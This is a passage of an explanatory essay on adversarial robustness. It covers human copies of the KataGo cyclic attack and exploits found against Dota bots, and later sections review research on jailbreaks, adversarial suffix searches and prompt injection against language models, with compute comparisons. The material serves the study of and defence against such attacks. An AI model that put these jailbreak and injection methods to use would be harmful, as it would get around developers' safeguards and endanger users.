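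Pelrine also needed very little access to the bot. His 15 even games on KGS used about 1,700 moves from the bot, at around 115 per game. Training the cyclic adversary used about 136 million moves from its victims, roughly 80,000 times as many, plus 41 billion network evaluations. Pelrine's practice games would add to the 1,700, but nobody has published how many he played.

### How a person carries out the attack

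Wang and colleagues describe the human version as three steps, with a fourth task running alongside them.

1. The player sets up a group of stones and lets the program surround it, or lures the program into doing so. The program's surrounding stones form the ring.
2. The player surrounds the ring from outside.
3. The player makes the capture certain before the program detects the danger and defends.
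4. Throughout, the player secures enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

The fourth task is where Pelrine's one loss on KGS went wrong.

The four games that the paper illustrates all follow this plan. The table gives the move numbers, counting both players' moves.

| Opponent | Inside group or ring's frame in place | Ring surrounded | Program resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
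| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | 41 | 133 | 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine extra stones | 38 | 141 | 227 |

In the KataGo game, Pelrine had arranged the stones by move 95 so that filling the gap in the ring was KataGo's best move. Against Leela Zero, he passed up a safe connecting move at about the same stage to keep building the second wall. This gave Leela Zero a chance to save itself by capturing one of the groups around its ring, but it didn't take it.

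Pelrine's attack was even rougher in the nine-stone game. The bot's extra stones surrounded the inside group from the start, which made the first step slightly harder. Pelrine's outer wall had many defects when he closed it at move 141. The bot could easily have made a safe group inside it or captured key stones, but it did neither in the next 86 moves.

The attacker doesn't need to play precisely. In the even game on KGS, the bot could still have saved its ring until move 189. That gave it about 28 turns after the wall was complete, and a strong human in its position would need only one.

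### A rough scale of difficulty

Pelrine later copied four of the attacks on the programs that Tseng and colleagues tested, again studying the game records beforehand and playing without computer help.

| Attack | Victim | Victim's visits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Transformer | 65,536 | Won; the easiest of the four |
| Big | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Won on the third try |
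| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Won after more than 20 tries |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Won |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | Failed on several tries |

Against the transformer, he used an inside group like the ones in the original cyclic adversary's wins. He gave the groups around the ring plenty of liberties, so that the transformer would have had to detect the danger early to escape. This version of the transformer had won two of its three games against professionals.

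The hard part of the big attack was getting the size of the inside group right. It had to be large, but if it was too large, the program could invade it, or the ring might connect to the program's other groups. Otherwise, making a ring bigger is a simple goal. The big adversary had trained against the May 2024 network, but Pelrine played the December 2023 one so that he could compare the result with his copy of the continuous attack.

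The continuous attack needed several components to work together, including a distinctive cutting shape, and it kept failing even when he built the shapes carefully. In the game he won, his final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose. He thinks this may have made KataGo less likely to search the follow-up moves against the ring.

The continuous adversary doesn't seem to use this double threat. Either it exploits blind spots too subtle for a person to identify from the game records, or its strategy has another element that Pelrine missed. So Pelrine partly invented his own attack in that game. His attack may also be robust, since KataGo made the same critical mistake when it searched 4,096 positions.

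The number of tries is weak evidence of how hard each attack is. A first win on the third try is consistent with a success rate anywhere from 1% to 84%. One win after more than 20 tries is consistent with rates up to about 17%, so the two ranges overlap. Pelrine also appears to have attempted the continuous attack first. If so, he had already played more than 20 games against the same network when he tried the big attack, and some of the difference comes from learning.

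The order of difficulty for people roughly matches the order of compute used to train the attacks. Fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days for the big adversary, 409 for the transformer's adversary, 1,098 for the continuous adversary and 1,697 for the gift adversary. Only the first two are swapped on Pelrine's scale. With four attacks, a match at least this close would happen by chance about one time in six, and the adversaries had different starting points. The pattern is worth checking on a larger set of attacks, because if it holds, training compute would be a rough guide to how easily people can copy an exploit.

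Tseng and colleagues report no human copies of the attacks on the final victim of the nine rounds of attack and defence.

### Why the gift attack resists copying

The shapes for the gift attack are fairly easy to set up, and Pelrine found it quite simple to make KataGo blunder when it played without search. His main difficulty there was keeping KataGo's lead small enough for the blunder to change the result.

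With search, he had to get KataGo to examine the gift enough to play it but not enough to find the trap, as described earlier. KataGo will probably play elsewhere if there are valuable moves there. If there are none, the adversary has nothing better to do elsewhere either, so KataGo's search predicts that it will stay in the area and take the stones, and then finds what comes next.

A simplified calculation shows why this gets harder as search increases. KataGo usually plays the move that its search has visited most. Suppose the search discovers the trap once it has spent *m* visits on the gift. For the attack to work, the gift must be the most visited move and still have fewer than *m* visits, so every other move must have fewer than *m* too. If the search makes *n* visits in total, the number of moves sharing them must be more than

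n / m

If *m* were 50, the attacker would need at least 11 moves sharing the search at 512 visits and at least 82 at 4,096, with the gift getting slightly more visits than any of the others. The value 50 is only an illustration, and real searches are messier. Pelrine could not see KataGo's visit counts during a game, let alone balance them across the board. Even the gift adversary, which could run KataGo's network on any position, did much worse above about 1,024 visits.

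A ring doesn't require such balance. Distractions elsewhere on the board only help, and the player can delay the capture, whereas the gift attack always does its damage within a few moves. A person can plan distractions and delays just by looking at the board.

### Other players

Other people have also used the cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues list wins over KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Tencent's FineArt is closed-source, so an attacker can't download it and train against it. Wang and colleagues had suggested that someone might learn an attack on an open program and use it against a closed one, and a human win over FineArt is an example.

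Tseng and colleagues also list Golaxy, another closed Chinese program, as vulnerable, but they don't say who beat it or how. The early evidence was a video in which Golaxy misjudged test positions containing rings. This is weaker evidence than a win, because a player would also have to reach such a position from an empty board.

Neither paper gives these players' ranks, the number of games they lost, or how long they took to learn the attack. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion where Wu explained his theory about rings, one of the researchers mentioned a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who also appeared to have beaten versions of KataGo while giving them nine stones. If so, at least one other person has repeated Pelrine's most striking result, but that user's strength is unknown.

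In one reported case, a player who had taken up Go only for the research project could not beat KataGo using the adversary's strategy, according to *Champion Model Is No Go*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article concludes that the strategy mattered less than specific flaws in KataGo.

But the strategy it describes, securing one corner and scattering stones elsewhere, is the passing attack, so the failure doesn't show that a novice can't carry out the cyclic attack.

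The novice's result is hard to interpret, even for the passing attack, because the article doesn't say how many games the novice played, with which colour, or how much KataGo was searching. Against KataGo without search, Wang and colleagues' edge-playing script often won as White but almost never as Black, so crude imitation can work under the right conditions.

Nobody seems to have published a test of novices attempting the cyclic attack. They would probably find it much harder to carry out than to stop, because stopping it can take a single move, while the attacker has to build two groups of stones over a hundred moves, keep them alive, and track the score. Pelrine's sloppy walls suggest that the attack takes much less skill than he has, but how much less is unknown.

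### What a learning study would measure

One expert can show that a human can copy the attack. To find out how much effort this takes, researchers would need to teach the attack to players of different strengths and record their results, including the failures.

A basic version could recruit players at four or five ranks, from beginner to strong amateur, and have them all play the same KataGo network with the same number of visits. The main result would be how many hours of study and how many games each player needed to reach a set win rate, say 50%. A first win would be a poor measure because it depends so much on luck. Players who never reach the set win rate should stay in the data, along with their hours of study.

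The information players receive matters as much as their rank. One group could get a written explanation of the ring, another only the adversary's game records, and a third could be told only that KataGo has a weakness. A fourth group, told nothing, would show how many players beat the program without help. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the adversary's games help players beyond knowing that an exploit exists.

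Afterwards, the players could face a program they hadn't practised against, to test whether they had learned a general idea or only how to beat one program. They could then play a defended network, to test whether they can adapt without a newly trained adversary to study.

Each group needs more than one player but doesn't have to be very large. If 10 out of 20 players at some rank learned the attack, the 95% confidence interval for the share who can learn it would run from 27% to 73%. That is wide, but it would distinguish an attack nearly everyone at that rank can learn from one that only a few can.

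The closest evidence so far comes from StarCraft, where Huang and colleagues tracked ROA-Star's falling win rate as three professionals each played it 20 times. The players looked for the agent's weaknesses themselves, without being taught any.

### Who gets the credit

A LessWrong post originally claimed that people had "un-solved" Go. One commenter called this misleading, because the people were using a strategy that a training run had found with a large amount of compute.

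The post's author replied that this was ordinary preparation. A chess player facing Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer. If the computer found a refutation of one of Carlsen's favourite openings and the player used it to win, the win would still be the player's. The same would be true if the refutation came from a friend or from a book Carlsen hadn't read.

The commenter argued that if a player found a weakness in Carlsen by querying a perfect simulation of him millions of times, it would be borderline whether the player had beaten him. The author replied that nobody can memorise a huge tree of winning moves, so the computer has to supply something short and general enough for a person to apply in new positions. Go and chess players call that a tactic or a strategy.

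I think the author is right about who won the games — a point about the games' results.

Pelrine chose every move himself and adapted the plan to programs the adversary rarely beat, but he used a weakness that had already taken compute to find. KataGo had been public since 2019, and anyone could play an unchanged version as often as they liked. Wang and colleagues remark that people who play a fixed bot repeatedly and adjust to it are in a sense running adversarial attacks on it. Even so, apparently no human player had found the ring before a computer did.

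Finding the attack took 2,223 GPU-days, counting the adversary's whole training, which is more than a human needed in order to copy it. The adversary had not yet started building rings at 164 GPU-days, and by 750 it was using them to win most games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Someone reading its games during training could therefore have seen the idea between those points, when the adversary had used 0.8% to 3.5% as much compute as KataGo's training. The early rings closed too late to work against a deep search, but a strong player might have fixed that unaided, much as Pelrine added his own double threat to the continuous attack.

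The attack also has to be discovered only once. After it is published, other players need only time to learn it, and Go players online soon found further variants of the ring without training an AI. KataGo's developer therefore faced a threat that, after publication, required much less compute than the 10% ratio suggests.

Counting a human copy as an attack with zero training compute would be the opposite mistake, because every exploit that a person can learn would then have a ratio of zero once it was public, and the ratio would no longer distinguish between victims. The same problem arises when an attacker is allowed to copy the victim's weights.

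### Exploits that people found unaided

In the video game Dota 2, people found exploits without a specialised attacker to learn from. The game is normally played by two teams of five, with each person controlling one hero, and each team tries to destroy the other's base. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy, and towers defend each side.

OpenAI first built a bot for a one-on-one version of the game. In August 2017 it beat several leading professionals, including Sumail, the top one-on-one player, by 6–0. Sumail called it unbeatable. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes what happened when the company then let players at a live event try to beat the bot by any means possible. They played more than 1,000 games, and their successful methods fell into three types:

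- **Leading the creeps away.** The player repeatedly got the bot's newly arrived creeps to chase them around the map. Dozens of creeps ended up following the player, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- **Buying speed.** Two items, the orb of venom and wind lace, made the player much faster than the bot at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then had to use the lead to get a second.
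- **Landing early spells.** The player killed the bot at the start by hitting it with three to five damage spells in quick succession. This took great skill, and the players who managed it had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, when 58% of all players were below 3,000.

Like the ring, the first two are plans that another player could follow from a description. The third depends on execution, so knowing about it doesn't help most people.

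A thousand games is about a thousandth of what the cyclic adversary played. Unlike the adversary, the players already knew their game, Dota, and could try tricks that work on people or other bots. The bot was also easier to surprise. A few days earlier, the professional Pajkatt had won a game by buying a magic wand unusually early, because the bot had never trained against that choice. OpenAI added it to the training and expected similar fixes to work for the three exploits. The company doesn't report how many of the 1,000 games people won, so their success rate can't be compared with Pelrine's.

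Its five-player successor, OpenAI Five, was much harder to beat. It had trained for ten months on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, in two straight games. OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that clever strategies could exploit the earlier bot and said it didn't know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. To find out, the company opened the Arena, where anyone could play OpenAI Five for a little over three days.

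Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. That record overstates how thoroughly people tested it because, according to Packt Hub, human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Without those games, it had 4,075 wins and 42 losses, a win rate of 99.0%. GamesBeat reports the 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate, which belongs to the larger total.

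The first human win came after 459 games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. If the bots' 42 losses had fallen at random, the chance of waiting that long for the first one would have been about 7%, which is weak evidence that people improved as the event went on.

The losses were also concentrated. One team won ten games and three others each won three in a row, so four teams account for at least 19 of the 42 losses. Ten wins suggest that the team had found a method, but a very strong team might also win ten by playing many games. Knowing how many games the team lost would help distinguish these explanations.

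The Arena result is good evidence that ordinary opponents rarely beat OpenAI Five, but it gives little indication of what a trained adversary would have found. Players had only three days to look for a weakness, and five people had to coordinate to test an idea. The Go players who missed the ring had about three years, and each could experiment alone. OpenAI announced the agent's retirement from competition three days before the Arena opened, and there seems to be no published attack trained against it.

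## The same cost comparison for language models and other games

If nobody can make a strongly superhuman program robust in a game as self-contained as Go, Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended real-world uses. Researchers have fooled many other kinds of AI system, but they have rarely compared the compute used for the attack with the compute used to train the victim. The main exception is work on language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots.

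### Attack compute as a share of pretraining

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The team, which included Tseng and Gleave from the Go papers, used models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They turned most of the models into classifiers, which label an email as spam or not spam, for example. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, so an attack has as clear a result as a game of Go.

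The attacks add a short string of text to a message, and an automatic search looks for a string that makes the model choose the wrong label. The main attack uses the model's weights, so it has more access than the Go adversaries had.

Howe and colleagues divide the compute for this search by the compute for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to read one token (a word or part of a word) and about 6N to learn from one. If an attack makes the model read T tokens, and pretraining used D tokens, the ratio is roughly

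2NT / 6ND = T / 3D

Model size cancels out, so the same search takes the same share of pretraining compute for every Pythia model, since they all trained on 300 billion tokens. For most of the Qwen2.5 models, which trained on an estimated 10.5 trillion tokens, the share is 35 times smaller. As with KataGo, longer training lowers the share even if the attack gets no easier.

Against undefended Pythia spam classifiers, an attack using about a millionth of pretraining compute succeeded half the time. This is far less than the 10% for the cyclic attack on KataGo, but the spam attack needs a new search for each email, while the Go adversary can keep winning games indefinitely. At a millionth per email, 10% of pretraining compute would be enough to attack 100,000 emails.

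Success grows smoothly with compute. If ρ is the chance of success and κ the attacker's compute, the results roughly follow

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a

with constants a and b that depend on the model, the task and the attack. Doubling the compute multiplies the odds of success by 2^a. A developer could therefore run a small attack and estimate what a larger one would achieve. This wouldn't have worked in Go, where the original adversary's success against deep search came abruptly.

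### Larger models and trained defences

Making a model larger does not reliably protect it. When Pythia models classified film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and in a simple task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

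Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked messages, helped much more. Adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute cut the attack's success rate against the spam classifiers from 50% to less than 10%. That training took only about ten times as much compute as one attack on one email. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall because each example took more to process.

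The protection carried over to some attacks that were not used in training. It worked against a weaker search method, and in larger models it also worked fairly well when the hostile string appeared near the end of the message instead of at the very end. It did not reliably protect any model when the string came at the beginning.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender spends on adversarial training. For each model, the attacker's compute A grows with the defender's compute D roughly as

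A ∝ D^s, with s below 1

If s were 0.5, for instance, a defender who doubled their compute would force the attacker to use only 41% more. The attacker has the advantage at every size studied in the sense that the compute they need grows more slowly than the defender's. But the defender spends compute once for the whole model, while the attacker spends it again for every message.

The curves also shift in the defender's favour as models get larger. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. I would not put much weight on this yet, because the clearest trend comes from spam classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and the balance was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

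### The cost of getting a forbidden answer

Chatbot developers worry more about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counted the operations an attack needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. It tested three kinds of attack: a search that uses the model's weights, repeated rewriting by a second language model, and ready-made templates. Each attack could query the model at most ten times per request. The table gives the average compute per request, in trillions of operations.

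| Model | Search using weights | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3 (8 billion), pretrained only | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |

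Ehghaghi and colleagues don't divide these figures by training compute, but Howe and colleagues' estimate of the Qwen2.5 training data implies that pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model took roughly 4 × 10²³ operations. The most compute-intensive attack on it used about a billionth of that per request. That is only about two steps of the search, which suggests that the model was already easy to attack.

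From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, the compute used by the search rose 20-fold and that used by the templates only 2.8-fold. The second figure is probably too low for a real attacker, because it includes the compute used by an 8-billion-parameter model that judges whether each attempt worked. For the smallest Qwen model, this judge must account for most of the template attack's compute. An attacker who reads the replies doesn't need a judge. Without it, one template attempt on the largest Qwen model would take about 14 times as much compute as one on the smallest.

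The Tulu results are a better guide to how training affects robustness, because all four versions are the same size. The version trained only on example answers was the hardest to attack, and the two later training stages made the model easier to attack. On another model, Qwen3-4B, dedicated safety training meant that the rewriting and template attacks needed more compute, but the search's success rate on the same requests rose from 36% to 67%.

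### Letting the model reason for longer

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer, much as KataGo can search more positions before a move. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of longer reasoning on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

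In one set of tests, models had to solve a maths problem despite text that an attacker had added to the prompt to make them give a particular wrong answer. In another, they had to answer a question using a web page that contained an attacker's instructions. With the attacker's resources held fixed, longer reasoning pushed the attacker's success rate towards zero in most of these tests, although the models had not been trained specifically to resist the attacks.

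Longer reasoning made little difference when an automated attacker could reword harmful requests freely. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, often by removing any sign of bad intent. Zaremba and colleagues point out that answering the reworded request might not break the rules, so this result partly reflects unclear rules.

They also had 40 people try to get forbidden answers from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. A success took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, 22.6 at the highest, and about 16 at each of the three levels between. Each average covers about 20 successes, so the difference between the lowest and highest levels is only just larger than chance would easily explain. If the difference is real, the extra reasoning roughly doubles the attacker's work, but the defender has to run it on every request, including harmless ones.

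Later studies found that the benefit depends on the model and on what the attacker can see. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer, but the effect reverses if the attacker can read the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust. In Go, too, deeper search stopped some attacks and did much less against others. None of these three studies relates the attacker's compute to the victim's training compute, so we can't use them to calculate ratios like those for KataGo.

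### Chess, poker, Stratego and other games

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report how much compute it takes to train an attacker against a strong chess, poker or Stratego agent.

In chess, the closest attempt is still by Timbers and colleagues, whose exploiter failed against the later versions of their AlphaZero. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes an automatic search for positions where Leela Chess Zero, a strong open program, gives inconsistent evaluations. These inconsistencies are real errors, but an opponent would have to reach those positions in a game and win from them.

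Poker researchers often use a hand-written attacker called local best response, which looks a short way ahead and relies on simple rules of thumb about poker. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) reports that this attacker lost heavily to a new agent after four days of training. This is weak evidence that the agent is robust, because local best response can miss weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues found that it won only 65% of what a perfect opponent would have won against a player that acts at random in a simplified poker game, while their trained exploiter won 99%. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents an agent that learns to exploit its opponents, but those opponents are deliberately flawed bots in two miniature poker games.

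The closest thing to a compute figure comes from Liar's Poker, where *Beyond Reasoning* tested Solly, an agent about as good as elite human players in a reduced version of the game. The exploiters trained for 1 million steps each. In the two-player game, Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against the exploiter, which is a modest edge for the exploiter compared with the lopsided losses of KataGo. In the three-player game, exploiters earned about 1 unit per round against a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against much later versions. *Beyond Reasoning* mentions versions trained for 5 million steps or more, so an exploiter used at most a fifth as many steps as those versions. The compute ratio could be quite different, because the two training methods may not use the same compute per step.

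*Reinforcement Learning* compares methods for training agents to play the fighting game Street Fighter. A trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against agents from every method. This shows that the agents had weaknesses, but not how much compute it took to find them compared with the compute used to train the agents.

Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, would be a good game for measuring how much compute a specialised attacker needs. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a superhuman agent called Ataraxos for less than $8,000. They tested it over 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, who knew that it would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen.

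This is a much better test than the one DeepMind gave its earlier Stratego agent, DeepNash. DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games against people who did not know they were playing a program. In a later demonstration at the 2023 world championship, it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. But KataGo also did well against people for years before anyone trained an adversary against it.

The code for Ataraxos is public, so even an attack that took as much compute as training the agent would cost only a few thousand dollars. The same is true of an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained it in seven days on four GPUs, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Neither group reports training an attacker against its finished agent. Because these agents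 cost so little to train, an attack could easily take more compute than the training did, as happened with the Go transformer, so the attack's absolute cost would be more informative than the ratio.

### Does the result from Go carry over?

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should favour the defender. The programs play far better than any human, attackers can make only legal moves, and learning to resist an attack need not conflict with learning to play well. A chatbot, by contrast, has to handle almost any text, and one trained to resist attacks may also refuse harmless requests more often.

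But the attackers in Go also had important advantages. The victim never changed, every game ended in a clear win or loss, and the attackers could play a million games. A company that hosts a language model can update it, block suspicious accounts and limit how much each user sends. Someone trying to manipulate an automated assistant may not find out whether an attempt worked.

But attackers of language models often don't need those advantages. Zaremba and colleagues' testers needed 11 to 23 attempts per success, not millions. Attackers can also prepare an attack on a hosted model by using a downloaded open model, which stays fixed and which they can query as often as they like. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this approach, strings prepared on one model worked on another for 15% of requests.

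A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that Go adds much to the evidence on language models. Direct measurements already show that some language models take little compute to attack. The suspected cause of KataGo's weakness is that self-play almost never produces endangered rings, and this has no obvious counterpart in a model that learns mainly from human text. Weak attackers also seem to struggle against strong language models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker, whereas the Go adversary beats a superhuman program despite losing to beginners.

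These two results conflict less than they seem to. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers imitated human testers and relied on general ability, while the Go adversary trained for a million games against one victim. A weak model trained that much against a single target might do far better.

I think the way the defences failed is the part of the Go result that carries over best. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had practised on but lost to new versions. Howe and colleagues' classifiers learned to resist hostile text near the end of a message but remained vulnerable to it at the beginning. The two kinds of system learned in very different ways, so self-play can't fully explain this pattern. However, we can't use the 10% ratio to estimate how much compute it takes to attack a language model.

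The objection about the attackers' advantages is still largely untested, even in Go. Researchers could test it by repeating the attack on KataGo with a cap on the number of games, or by letting KataGo keep learning while the adversary trains, but neither experiment appears in the two Go papers.
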